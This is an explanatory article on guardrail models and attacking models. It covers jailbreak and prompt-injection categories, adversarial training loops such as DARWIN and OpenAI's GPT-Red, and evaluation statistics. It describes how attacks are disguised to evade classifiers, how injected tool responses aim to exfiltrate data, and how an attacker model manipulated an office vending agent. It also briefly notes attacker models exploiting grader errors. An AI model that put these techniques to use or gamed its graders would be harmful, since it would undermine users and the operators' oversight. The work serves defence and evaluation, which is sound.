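# Red-teaming models as runtime guardrails for language models, and how they are evaluated

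## What a guardrail model is and what a red-teaming model does

A guardrail model is a classifier that runs beside a language model in a live product. It reads the language model's input, its output, or both, and decides whether to flag each item. The surrounding software can then block whatever it flags. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes the job as reading a piece of content, judging whether it is safe and, if not, naming the policy it breaks. The firm carried out this comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes guardrail models itself. Only the main model, the production language model that the guardrail model protects, chats and answers questions.

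Developers train main models to refuse harmful requests, which gives the models some protection of their own. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025), a paper from the security vendor Javelin, attributes the spread of separate guardrails to the failure of this training to stop attackers on its own. AI laboratories have also been training models to attack other models, to find weaknesses before outsiders do. The two approaches can be combined by using a model trained to attack, or trained against an attacker, to detect attacks in live traffic. Whether an operator can rely on such a detector depends on what its training rewarded and how its performance was measured.

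### One request through a production system

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague. A guardrail model can read the user's prompt before the main model does. It can then check the main model's call to the tool that fetches the page, the page that comes back as the tool response, and the final answer to the user. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists these four points. It marks the checks on tool calls and tool responses as preview features only for agents, which are main models that act through tools.

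A guardrail's position determines what it can catch. Checking the prompt saves computation, because the main model doesn't run if the prompt is blocked, but this check misses any instruction hidden in the web page. Checking the answer covers the result regardless of how the attack got in. In the design in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the output check is the last one before the user and can stop a bad response even after an attack has influenced the agent. That would be too late for the email in the example, because the agent sends it through a tool call before there is a final answer to inspect.

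The context a guardrail model is given also affects what it can catch. Google's screening service, Model Armor, inspects each prompt and each response separately, does not track the conversation and does not decode encoded text, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a classifier reading only the output could miss answers that look innocent without the prompt that produced them. They replaced their separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the prompt first, then evaluates the response in batches, together with the prompt, while the main model is still writing it.

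### From a score to a decision

A guardrail model typically gives an item x a score s(x), for instance between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold t. The guardrail flags the item if s(x) ≥ t. Lowering t flags more attacks but also more harmless text.

In practice, the score is sometimes hard to obtain. *DARWIN* (2026), which develops an attacker and a guardrail side by side, compares its guardrail with six others and lists the rule for reading each one's verdict. For Google's ShieldGemma, the rule compares the probability that the next word is "Yes" with the probability that it is "No". For Meta's Llama Guard 3, the evaluator reads whether the model wrote "safe" or "unsafe". When a guardrail is used this way, the operator has no threshold to adjust.

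Commercial services offer a few coarse settings, and their names can mislead. On "High", Google Cloud's service flags only content that is almost certainly a violation. On a filter strength of "HIGH", Amazon's service blocks content even when its confidence is low, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Two companies that both set their guardrail to "high" may therefore have nearly opposite policies. Microsoft's settings for hate or violence are based on the severity of the content, not on confidence. Cunningham and colleagues instead set their threshold so that the exchange classifier could flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and accepted whatever detection rate resulted.

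A guardrail can flag text without blocking it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer a mode that only records detections, which lets an operator test a threshold without refusing anybody. Microsoft therefore returns "detected" and "filtered" as separate values. If "detected" is true and "filtered" is false for an attack, the main model still received it. Anyone reading production logs has to know which value they are looking at.

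A guardrail can also escalate what it flags for a closer check. In the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one that uses more compute. A false alarm at the first stage takes some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so the team could set the threshold loosely enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collection. However, attacks that the first classifier misses never reach the second.

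*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) proposes giving the guardrail's verdict to the main model as advice. An ordinary guardrail is a hard gate. If it labels the prompt x "safe", the user gets the main model's response, and if it labels x "harmful", the user gets a refusal. The advisory version puts the label c and a short explanation e in front of the prompt, x̃ = [c, e] + x, and the main model responds to x̃. The user can therefore still get an answer when the guardrail wrongly labels a prompt harmful. But this leaves the final decision to the main model, which the attacker is trying to manipulate.

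### Two meanings of "red-teaming model"

Red teaming means probing a system for weaknesses by attacking it. In OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a "red teaming model" produces attacks. OpenAI used one model to brainstorm things that ChatGPT should refuse to explain, and trained another to trick the target model into explaining them. The second model's reward combined the verdict of OpenAI's moderation models, rules specific to each goal, and a bonus for attacks unlike earlier ones. Readers could just as easily take "red teaming model" to mean a different kind of model, one that recognises attacks.

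The reward just described depends on whether an attack works, so it doesn't measure whether the attacking model can recognize attacks. The model never has to sort attacks from ordinary traffic, so it isn't penalized for mistaking a harmless request for an attack. It outputs prompts rather than the scores a detector produces. It also learns whatever works on the particular targets in its training, while a detector has to handle attacks that other people invented for other purposes.

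A red-teaming model could still be a useful starting point for a detector, because to write attacks that work, it probably has to represent internally something about what makes them work. This is plausible and testable, but the test has to measure detection on data that includes plenty of harmless text. A high attack success rate against a main model can't replace that test.

An attacking model can have three roles. It can test how well a system withstands attacks, generate attacks that become labelled training examples for a main model or a guardrail model, or act as a detector that reads live traffic itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that tests OpenAI's main models and supplies attacks for their training. According to the paper, OpenAI keeps this model separate from everything it deploys.

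### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its rules forbid. Prompt injection is text meant to replace the developer's or user's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in a web page, file or tool response. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the user may well be the victim. System-prompt extraction is an attempt to make the model reveal its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists it separately, as prompt leakage.

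The attackers' aims differ too. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the research paper behind OpenAI's announcement, notes that jailbreakers try to elicit severely unsafe content, while attackers using indirect injection may try to elicit any behaviour the user did not want, even a reply in a different language. Therefore, no single grader can tell from the response whether an injection succeeded.

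Sources classify jailbreaking and prompt injection differently. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of risks from the software-security foundation OWASP, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. AWS treats the two as separate. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, classes jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompting attack. It groups all attacks by what the attacker wants to compromise, so one technique can appear under several headings. Microsoft divides attacks by whether the user or a third party carries them out. Detection rates for "prompt injection" from two different products may therefore cover different kinds of attack.

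### Attack detection and content moderation

Content moderation is judging whether a text is harmful, while attack detection is judging whether someone is trying to get around the rules. The two tasks are easy to confuse because a harmful text is often also part of an attack.

If a user asks outright how to build a weapon, a content filter should flag the question, but an attack detector makes no error by not flagging it, because the user hasn't tried to get round anything. In AWS's own example of a prompt injection, a customer tells a bank's assistant to forget its role and explain how to bake a pizza. An attack detector should flag that request, though there is no reason for a content filter to do so.

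A message is harder to classify when a computer security lecturer pastes in a known attack and asks why it works. The lecturer is not attacking the model, but a detector that goes by wording alone will flag the message every time. AWS has a similar problem with developers, because a legitimate system prompt that tells the model what role to play reads much like a user's attempt to impose a new role. AWS therefore has developers tag the part of the input that came from the user, so that the filter judges only that part. In the two model-calling operations where this applies, an application without the tags gets no filtering of prompt attacks.

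These ambiguities end up in test data. WildGuardTest, a widely used public test set, includes a long request for help translating a historical novel for a class assignment, which ends by telling the model to override earlier requests. The test set labels this prompt a jailbreak. Datta and Rajasekar call the label an error because the purpose is academic, but a grader using AWS's definition of prompt injection, which depends on overriding instructions rather than on harm, might well flag it too. ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a public chatbot demo, has human labels for both toxicity and jailbreaking. Artificial Analysis, which scores guardrails on harm, reports that roughly 7% of ToxicChat's test portion is toxic. Datta and Rajasekar, who score guardrails on attacks, count 204 positives among 10,165 prompts, or 2%, presumably because they included only the jailbreaks.

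A defence against jailbreaks may work by moderating content. Cunningham and colleagues label their training exchanges by whether they contain harmful content that calls for a refusal, and in their tests that content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their classifier is not meant to catch jailbreaks that seek other forbidden content.

Some guardrail models moderate content and others detect malicious prompts. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, was among the first open guardrail models and moderated both prompts and responses. More moderators followed in 2024, including WildGuard from the research institute Ai2 and Google's ShieldGemma, as did smaller classifiers for malicious prompts, such as Meta's PromptGuard. Datta and Rajasekar complain that the moderators, which usually have two billion parameters or more, are slow, and that existing tools either fail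 to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections or cover only one of them. In 2025, according to *TRACE* (2026), NVIDIA released NemotronGuard and Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, which comes in three sizes and was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026, is designed to reason about risk and can judge by user-defined categories. Artificial Analysis' comparison includes several models that take a written policy at run time, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

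### The basic measures

Imagine a test with 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, in which a guardrail model at a given threshold produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A model that flags 90 of 100 attacks and 20 of 1,000 harmless items has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Artificial Analysis reports specificity, the share of harmless items that the model does not flag, which is 98% in this example. Both rates can change with the threshold and the set of items tested. The share of flags that are correct, 90 of 110 in this example, also depends on how common attacks are and falls steeply when they are rare.

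AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the fraction of all pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt in which the attack has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. This test has 100,000 such pairs, so a count of 97,000 gives an AUC of 0.97. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1. Computing AUC requires a score for each prompt, so a "safe" or "unsafe" label is not enough.

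The attack success rate measures the whole system, including the main model. Suppose the operator blocks the 90 flagged attacks, and the main model refuses 6 of the 10 that get past the guardrail and complies with the other 4. The attack success rate is then 4%, although the guardrail missed 10%. If the 100 attacks were five attempts at each of 20 goals, and the 4 successes fell on 4 different goals, the same results give a success rate of 20% when counted by goal.

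Published figures use both ways of counting, and others. For GPT‑Red, OpenAI averages over all attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand queries by their human testers. An attack counts as one if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, and each of those answers scores at least half as high on a marking scheme as the answer of a model with no safeguards.

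## How guardrail models are trained, with and without an attacking model

Developers usually train a guardrail model on a fixed set of prompts and answers that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. A newer approach adds an attacking model that searches for examples the guardrail misclassifies, so that developers can train the guardrail on them.

### Training on a fixed collection

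*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the ordinary process for training an open guardrail model from IBM. The team took the opening messages from a public set of conversations that Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research, and had three language models answer them. An annotation company then labelled 7,000 pairs of prompt and answer, with three people judging each pair. Because the annotators didn't always agree, the team combined their votes in two ways. Under the strict rule, a prompt counted as unsafe if two of the three people said so, and under the relaxed rule, one was enough. A guardrail trained on the relaxed labels will tend to flag more prompts, even at the same threshold.

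Other models wrote most of the attacks. Two versions of Mixtral, an open language model, wrote harmful prompts in 13 areas of risk and then rewrote them as attacks, using 24 revision strategies singly or three at a time. For jailbreaks, the team also ran automated attack tools against Mixtral and IBM's own models to check that the prompts worked on a real target.

A guardrail trained only on harmful text could score perfectly on that text by flagging everything, so the training data also needs harmless examples, including some that are hard to tell from harmful ones. Padhi and colleagues had Mixtral write harmless prompts that look harmful, in ten categories such as figurative language and historical events. They took the categories from XSTest, a public test of whether models refuse harmless questions. They also tested the finished guardrail on data derived from XSTest, so that part of the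 evaluation may overstate its performance.

For the last batch of human labels, the team ran a partly trained guardrail over the remaining examples and picked the 1,000 it was least certain about. This uses the annotation budget efficiently, but it can't find the cases where the guardrail is confident and wrong, which are the ones an attacker wants.

Developers then fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on the new examples. The guardrail reads a definition of the risk and the text to be judged, and answers "Yes" or "No". If it gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss is −ln p. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the average loss, which training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. Padhi and colleagues went through the data up to seven times and kept the version with the lowest loss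 on a separate validation set. They got better results starting from a model that already followed instructions than from one not yet trained to do so. They guess that safety training had already taught the instruction-following model to tell desirable from undesirable outcomes.

A guardrail of this kind can still provide a score, even though it answers in words. If z₁ and z₀ are the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word, then

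s = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀)).

Padhi and colleagues first add the raw scores of several variants of each word, because a model may split its answer among them.

Developers set the threshold last. They can choose a false-positive rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and then find the threshold that gives that rate on harmless text. With 10,000 harmless prompts and a limit of 0.1%, the guardrail may flag ten, so the developer sets the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score. With 1,000 prompts, the same limit allows only one false positive, so a single unusual prompt can change the threshold a lot. The harmless prompts also have to resemble the product's real traffic, because a threshold that works on general chat may block far too much at a company whose customers are security engineers.

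### Three kinds of detector and what they can learn by mistake

Fine-tuning rewards any feature that separates the attacks from the harmless prompts, whether or not it reflects what the labels are supposed to mean. If the attacks in the training set happen to be longer than the harmless prompts, the model will probably use length to tell them apart.

A small text classifier, such as Meta's PromptGuard, takes the least compute to run of any separate guardrail model. It converts the text into a list of numbers h and computes a score s = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and training sets the weights w and the constant b. It has limited capacity and little general knowledge, so it learns vocabulary and formatting most easily. It could therefore wrongly flag a lecturer who quotes a known attack and miss a real attack written in plain, polite prose.

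A language model that gives a verdict, such as Granite Guardian, takes more compute to run but can use knowledge from its earlier training. An operator can also give it a new definition of risk without retraining it. It is more likely to work out what a request is for, but it can also learn shortcuts. Mixtral wrote both the harmful and the harmless prompts in IBM's synthetic data, so its style doesn't reveal the label. But IBM applied the 24 revision strategies only to the harmful prompts. A guardrail could therefore do well on this data by recognising elaborate rewriting, whatever the prompt asks for.

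A probe applies a simple formula, often the same σ(w·h + b), to some of the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt, rather than to the text itself. Cunningham and colleagues combine probes with a separate classifier because probes add almost no computation. However, the developer needs access to the main model's internals and has to retrain the probe when that model changes. Activations may well contain information about intent, but they also contain information about topic, language and tone, and training selects whichever direction best separates the examples. A probe trained on questions about chemical weapons and questions about cooking could therefore end up detecting chemistry rather than intent.

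In principle, the remedy for all three is training data that includes harmful and harmless examples that look alike, and examples with the same intent that look different. Writing enough of these by hand is hard, and a developer can't know in advance which shortcut a model will take.

### Training a guardrail against an attacker

A guardrail stops learning once it is deployed, while attackers keep adapting. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) surveys ways to update a deployed guardrail and finds a gap in each. Operators can add rules, but a truly new attack matches none of them. They can store past attacks for comparison, but someone must have already caught the attack once. They can retrain when a second classifier or a detector of unusual inputs raises an alarm, but attacks that look like normal traffic never enter the training data.

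*Persona Guardrail* mostly revises a written list of permitted intents instead of retraining the guardrail. To find errors in unlabelled traffic, a stronger judge model rates each interaction without access to the guardrail's decision. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the two models disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the models agree, because both can make the same mistake.

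An attacking model searches for a guardrail's errors before real attackers find them. In *DARWIN*, a paper mostly from Zhejiang University, the attacker is Mistral 7B, an ordinary small language model used without further training. It disguises its attacks with strategies from a pool that grows from 50 to 200. A new strategy enters the pool only if it succeeds often enough against a test model. After every attempt, the attacker also updates a record of which strategies tend to work after which others.

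The guardrail starts as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and goes through 20 rounds of training. In each round, the attacker tries to disguise harmful prompts so that the current guardrail labels them safe, and harmless prompts so that it labels them unsafe. The attacker gets up to 20 attempts per prompt and stops at the first one the guardrail mislabels. If every attempt fails, the last one is still added to the training data, so the data also includes prompts the guardrail labeled correctly.

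Each disguised prompt keeps the label of the original prompt, regardless of how the guardrail classifies it. This works only if the disguise hasn't changed what the prompt asks for. A harmful request can become harmless when rewritten, and training on it as harmful would teach the guardrail to flag harmless prompts. A second language model, Gemma 4, therefore compares each disguised prompt with its original and discards the disguised version if the task or the correct label has changed.

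The guardrail G then trains on both versions of every prompt. With x for the original, x̃ for the disguised version, y for the correct label and ℓ for the loss described above, it minimises

L = E[ℓ(G(x̃), y)] + λ·E[ℓ(G(x), y)],

where E is the average over the training batch. The first term corrects mistakes on disguised prompts. The second stops the guardrail from getting worse on plain ones, and the team gives both equal weight by setting λ to 1.

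The harmless prompts need disguises for the reason that IBM's data illustrates. If every disguised prompt in training were harmful, the guardrail could reach a very low loss on them by learning to recognise disguise. It would then wrongly flag harmless requests with unusual framing, such as those from the lecturer and the novelist. Each round in *DARWIN* contains 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts in disguise, plus the 250 originals. One in ten prompts is harmful in both the disguised and original sets, so the presence of a disguise carries no information about the label. The type of disguise might still carry some, since the attacker looks for different effects on harmful and harmless prompts.

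The team tested this by removing the harmless examples in two steps. PIQA contains everyday questions about the physical world, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests on sensitive topics.

| Training | PIQA questions passed | JBB-Benign requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts left undisguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

When trained without disguised harmless prompts, the guardrail blocked almost one in five everyday questions. Its detection rate rose in both reduced versions of the method, so they would have looked like improvements if only detection had been measured. The full method still blocks a fifth of the harmless prompts in JBB-Benign, while YuFeng-XGuard, which has the highest detection rate of the six rival guardrails, blocks 41%.

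On nine public sets of harmful prompts, the finished guardrail detected 95.0% on average, compared with 89.0% for YuFeng-XGuard and 84.7% for Qwen3Guard, the model it was trained from. About two fifths of the improvement over Qwen3Guard comes from one set, S-Eval, where detection rose from 52% to 90%. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks posted online, detection rose from 80.4% to 95.2%. Average pass rates on six sets of ordinary questions were close to 100%, but these cover subjects like school science and arithmetic, which any guardrail should easily let through.

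Several variants were trained with the same budget and number of examples to measure how much the contest between attacker and guardrail contributes. A guardrail trained once on a fixed batch of attacks from the final, strongest attacker reached 89.6%. Attacking the current guardrail in every round with a fixed pool of 200 strategies gave 92.5%, and letting the pool evolve as well gave the full 95.0%. Training on good attacks without a contest was therefore enough for roughly half of the gain over Qwen3Guard. The paper lists a single random seed for training, so differences of two or three points could partly be due to chance.

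The nine public sets come from outside the loop in that other people compiled them. For a stricter test, the team sorted attacks by how they work, not just by wording, and kept some kinds out of both the attacker's development and the guardrail's training. The team applied 30 of these held-out strategies to 100 harmful requests that were also new to the guardrail. An early version of the guardrail missed 54% of these attacks, the final version missed 26%, and a guardrail trained with a fixed pool of 50 strategies missed 49%. Training against a changing attacker therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks, but the final version's miss rate on them is about five times its average on the public sets. The team also fixed the attacks in this test in advance and did not revise them after seeing how the guardrail responded.

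Qwen3Guard flags 98.2% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, in their published form. When *DARWIN*'s attacker revised the same requests, with up to 60 attempts at each, it got 99.7% of them past Qwen3Guard and needed 2.7 attempts on average.

Other teams use similar loops to protect agents. *WARD* (2026) protects agents that browse the web. Its attacker collects ten successful attacks for each site or platform, and the guardrail then trains on them, with rewards for giving the right label and locating the injection. In *FORK* (2026), the attacker and guardrail take turns training for four rounds each. Most of the guardrail's gains came early, after which the attack success rate stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each retrained attacker still did slightly better than its predecessor against the same guardrail.

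### GPT‑Red

OpenAI has run the largest published contest of this kind, with GPT‑Red as the attacker and main models, not guardrails, as the defenders. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement mentions real-time monitoring as a separate measure that continues alongside GPT‑Red. Neither the announcement nor the paper proposes using GPT‑Red to filter live traffic, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced such a use since. GPT‑Red's results are therefore evidence about training against an attacker and include no detection rates.

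The method is self-play reinforcement learning, in which the attacker and defenders improve by playing against each other for rewards. According to OpenAI's paper, each game starts with a realistic task for the defender, such as working through a set of emails or files. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting private data sent to an outside address, and one place where it may write, usually a single tool response. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the results, but only its final version counts.

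In simplified form, the attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward only if the attack does not achieve its goal and the defender completes the user's original task. If the defender abandons the task as soon as anything looks suspicious, neither side earns a reward. Like the harmless prompts in *DARWIN*, the requirement to complete the task prevents the defender from succeeding by refusing everything.

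The validity check v is meant to exclude unrealistic attacks. A real attacker might control the text of one web page but not the search tool that delivers it, so an attacking model that could change the tool would learn attacks that no real attacker could use. OpenAI checks validity with both programmed rules and language models, and gives invalid attacks no reward. For jailbreaks, where a grader compares the answer with the most harmful one possible, OpenAI adds two filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the model to reformat it, and the other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Some attacking models still found cases where the grader rather than the defender was wrong.

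OpenAI first tried this with a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The reward didn't encourage variety, since one attack that always worked on that defender earned as much as a hundred different ones. In a related experiment, OpenAI trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and it mainly learned to beat that defender and did worse on others. With many defenders, each robust to different attacks, the attacker had to learn each one's weaknesses. Attacks that an early version wrote for one of nine defenders often failed on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them.

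Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, ran into the same problem at Microsoft with much smaller models, and measured its effect on the defender. Their best defender cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a set of jailbreaks in a style that the attacker it trained against didn't use, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suspect that the attacker's narrow repertoire caused the smaller drop. Two published techniques for keeping a model's outputs varied didn't solve the problem, apparently because they encourage variety in wording and not in strategy. A weak attacker is also a problem. When both models started from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting poor attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Both difficulties are likely when a guardrail is trained against a single attacker.

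GPT‑Red was trained from GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. OpenAI tested it on rebuilt scenarios from a public 2025 contest in which human red-teamers had tried indirect prompt injections. Against GPT-5.1, GPT‑Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Part of that gap comes from access to the target. GPT-5.5, without any special training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender, and did much better once it could query it. GPT‑Red sometimes also sees the defender's complete record of actions, and often the probabilities behind its words, which outsiders rarely get. But GPT‑Red also succeeded in a less artificial setting. After practising on a simulation, it made an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office lower a price to $0.50, order a new item and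 sell it for the same amount, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6 and tested the result in several ways:

- It ranked a set of GPT‑Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
- It withheld one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and tested on those.
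- It withheld the whole area of agentic coding, in which the model works with files and software tools.
- It set GPT‑Red to attack the finished model in the scenarios of the 2025 contest, with full freedom to revise.
- It replayed the attacks that humans had written for that contest.

On the first three, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on every set and up to 89% on the best, so close to half of the attacks on the worst set may have worked. These tests are hard, and OpenAI notes that labelling and grading errors keep some scores below 100% for any model. In the fresh exercise by GPT-Red, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives about 3.8% for "stronger" prompt injections, presumably the same result, and points out that a sizable number would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. GPT-5.6 resisted all of the replayed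 human attacks, after a person checked the one apparent success and found a grading error.

The lowest failure rate in the announcement is 0.05%, for direct prompt injections by GPT‑Red. An early version of GPT‑Red had discovered a difficult category of direct injection; GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 fails on between one attack in two thousand and nearly one in two, depending on the test. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

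### When one attacker both trains and grades a defence

GPT‑Red wrote attacks for GPT-5.6's training and most of the attacks in its tests. If GPT‑Red never produces a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 is not trained to resist it, and its test scores are unlikely to reflect that weakness.

Testing a defence with GPT‑Red after training against it can understate the defence's failure rate. Let F(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds against the finished defence, and let q(a) be the share of GPT‑Red's attacks that are of type a. Training lowers F(a) where q(a) is large. A test by GPT‑Red then measures Σ q(a)F(a), which gives the most weight to those same attacks. The operator wants to know the failure rate against real attackers, Σ p(a)F(a), where p(a) is the share of their attacks that are of type a. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT‑Red covers the types that make up 80% of real attacks,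 and that the defence fails on 1% of those and on 50% of the rest. The test gives a failure rate of 1%, while the real rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%.

Guardrail developers face this as much as OpenAI does. *FORK* compared successive attackers and guardrails on the same 65 cases used in training, and it states that the scores "do not estimate held-out performance". *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) does not use its test cases to update either the attacker or the guardrail. It also trains a second guardrail in the same way but with a frozen archive of attack strategies, which separates the benefit of an evolving attacker from the benefit of more training. This is good practice, but test cases that are new to both models can still resemble the attacker's output.

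OpenAI's tests deal with the problem to different degrees. Splitting GPT‑Red's attacks into a weaker and a stronger half changes their difficulty, but they all still come from GPT‑Red. The paper labels this test "IID", meaning that the data come from the same distribution as the training data. Withholding datasets and the coding domain changes the tasks in which the attacks appear. The fresh exercise is more demanding because GPT‑Red can look for new weaknesses in the finished model, but it misses any that GPT‑Red can't find. For direct injections, five of the six test sets in the paper's comparison consist of attacks by OpenAI's attacking models. The sixth comes from Tensor Trust, an online game, and GPT-5.6 improved on that one too.

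The human attacks are OpenAI's best evidence on indirect injection. The people who wrote them had nothing to do with GPT‑Red, so a perfect score shows that GPT-5.6 hasn't merely memorised GPT‑Red's habits. But they wrote the attacks in 2025 for older models, so they couldn't see how GPT-5.6 reacted and try again. The attacks also cover only function calling, and they probably weren't very hard to resist, since humans had succeeded in just 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. OpenAI cautions that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT‑Red has missed.

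OpenAI's own figures suggest that the replay misses some attacks that would work. In scenarios from the same contest, the old human attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.6, but GPT‑Red, which could study the model and revise its attacks, succeeded in up to 4% of attempts. Replaying last year's attacks can't show whether skilled people with the same freedom would do better or worse than GPT‑Red.

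## What a detection rate means and what can be proved about a detector

An operator can't work out from a guardrail model's 95% detection rate alone how many of its alarms will be real, how many attacks it will miss in production, or whether a persistent attacker will get through. The answers also depend on how rare attacks are, which attacks arrive, how large the test was and how often an attacker can try. Four calculations with invented numbers illustrate these effects.

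### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A guardrail with a detection rate of 95% flags 95 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, about 0.9%, are real. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% reduces the false alarms to about 500, and 16% of all alarms are then real. For half of the alarms to be real, the guardrail would have to flag fewer than one harmless request in 10,000.

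The share of alarms that are real is called precision. With π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The ratio of real alarms to false ones has a simpler expression, π/(1 − π) × d/f. The first factor depends only on the traffic, and the second is what the guardrail contributes. Most of the room for improvement is in f. In the example, raising detection from 95% to 100% would lift precision from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it.

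*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, applies this calculation to a detector with near-perfect ranking scores. At a fixed threshold, 89.3% of the detector's alarms are real when one input in ten is an injection, but only 7.0% are real when one in a thousand is.

AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't reveal this problem. It also gives weight to thresholds that no operator would use, such as those that flag half of all harmless traffic. When *PIDS-Bench* compared its two fine-tuned detectors only at false-positive rates below 10%, the one with the worse overall ranking performed better. For similar reasons, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-tests injection detectors for agents, reports the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, though the example shows that even 1% can be far too high.

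A detector's measured precision also depends on which harmless items are in the test set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors of agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of runs, it raised about 12 false alerts for each real one. If it did catch 80%, it flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless runs. Its precision was 7.6% on the full test set, 11.7% when the harmless runs were all ordinary ones and 3.9% when they were all difficult ones.

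Low precision is sometimes acceptable. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on measuring defences against deception, points out that more false alarms can be justified when the response is a callback before a large transfer than when it is blocking routine calls. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, because attacks probably make up a larger share of those. Since operators rarely know the base rate, the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible values. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% when 0.1% are. At the lower base rate, the defence would have to flag a tenth as many harmless interactions to bring precision back to about 47%.

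### The mix of attacks

An overall detection rate is an average over attack categories, weighted by how many attacks of each category the test happens to contain. Suppose a guardrail has these detection rates in three categories, and two testers choose different proportions:

| Category | Detection rate | Share of first test | Share of second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 80% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 15% | 10% |
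| C | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| Overall | | 94.7% | 50.9% |

Both testers are correct. The first gets 0.80 × 99% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 94.7%, and the second gets 50.9% from the same guardrail.

Test sets tend to contain many attacks of the kinds that are easy to collect or generate. Real attackers have no reason to keep to those proportions. Once they notice that attacks in category C get through, they will send more of them, and the detection rate in production will move towards 40%. If attackers are free to choose, the rate in the weakest category is a better guide than the average. That rate is also likely to be the least precisely measured, because a category that makes up 5% of a 1,000-attack test contains only 50 attacks.

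### Small samples

Suppose the guardrail catches all 50 attacks in some category. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of 50 catches in a row would be (1 − m)^50. This chance falls to 5% when m is 5.8%. A perfect score on 50 attacks is therefore still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of nearly 6%. For n catches out of n, the limit is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. Supporting a claim that the guardrail misses less than 1% of attacks takes 299 attacks without a single miss.

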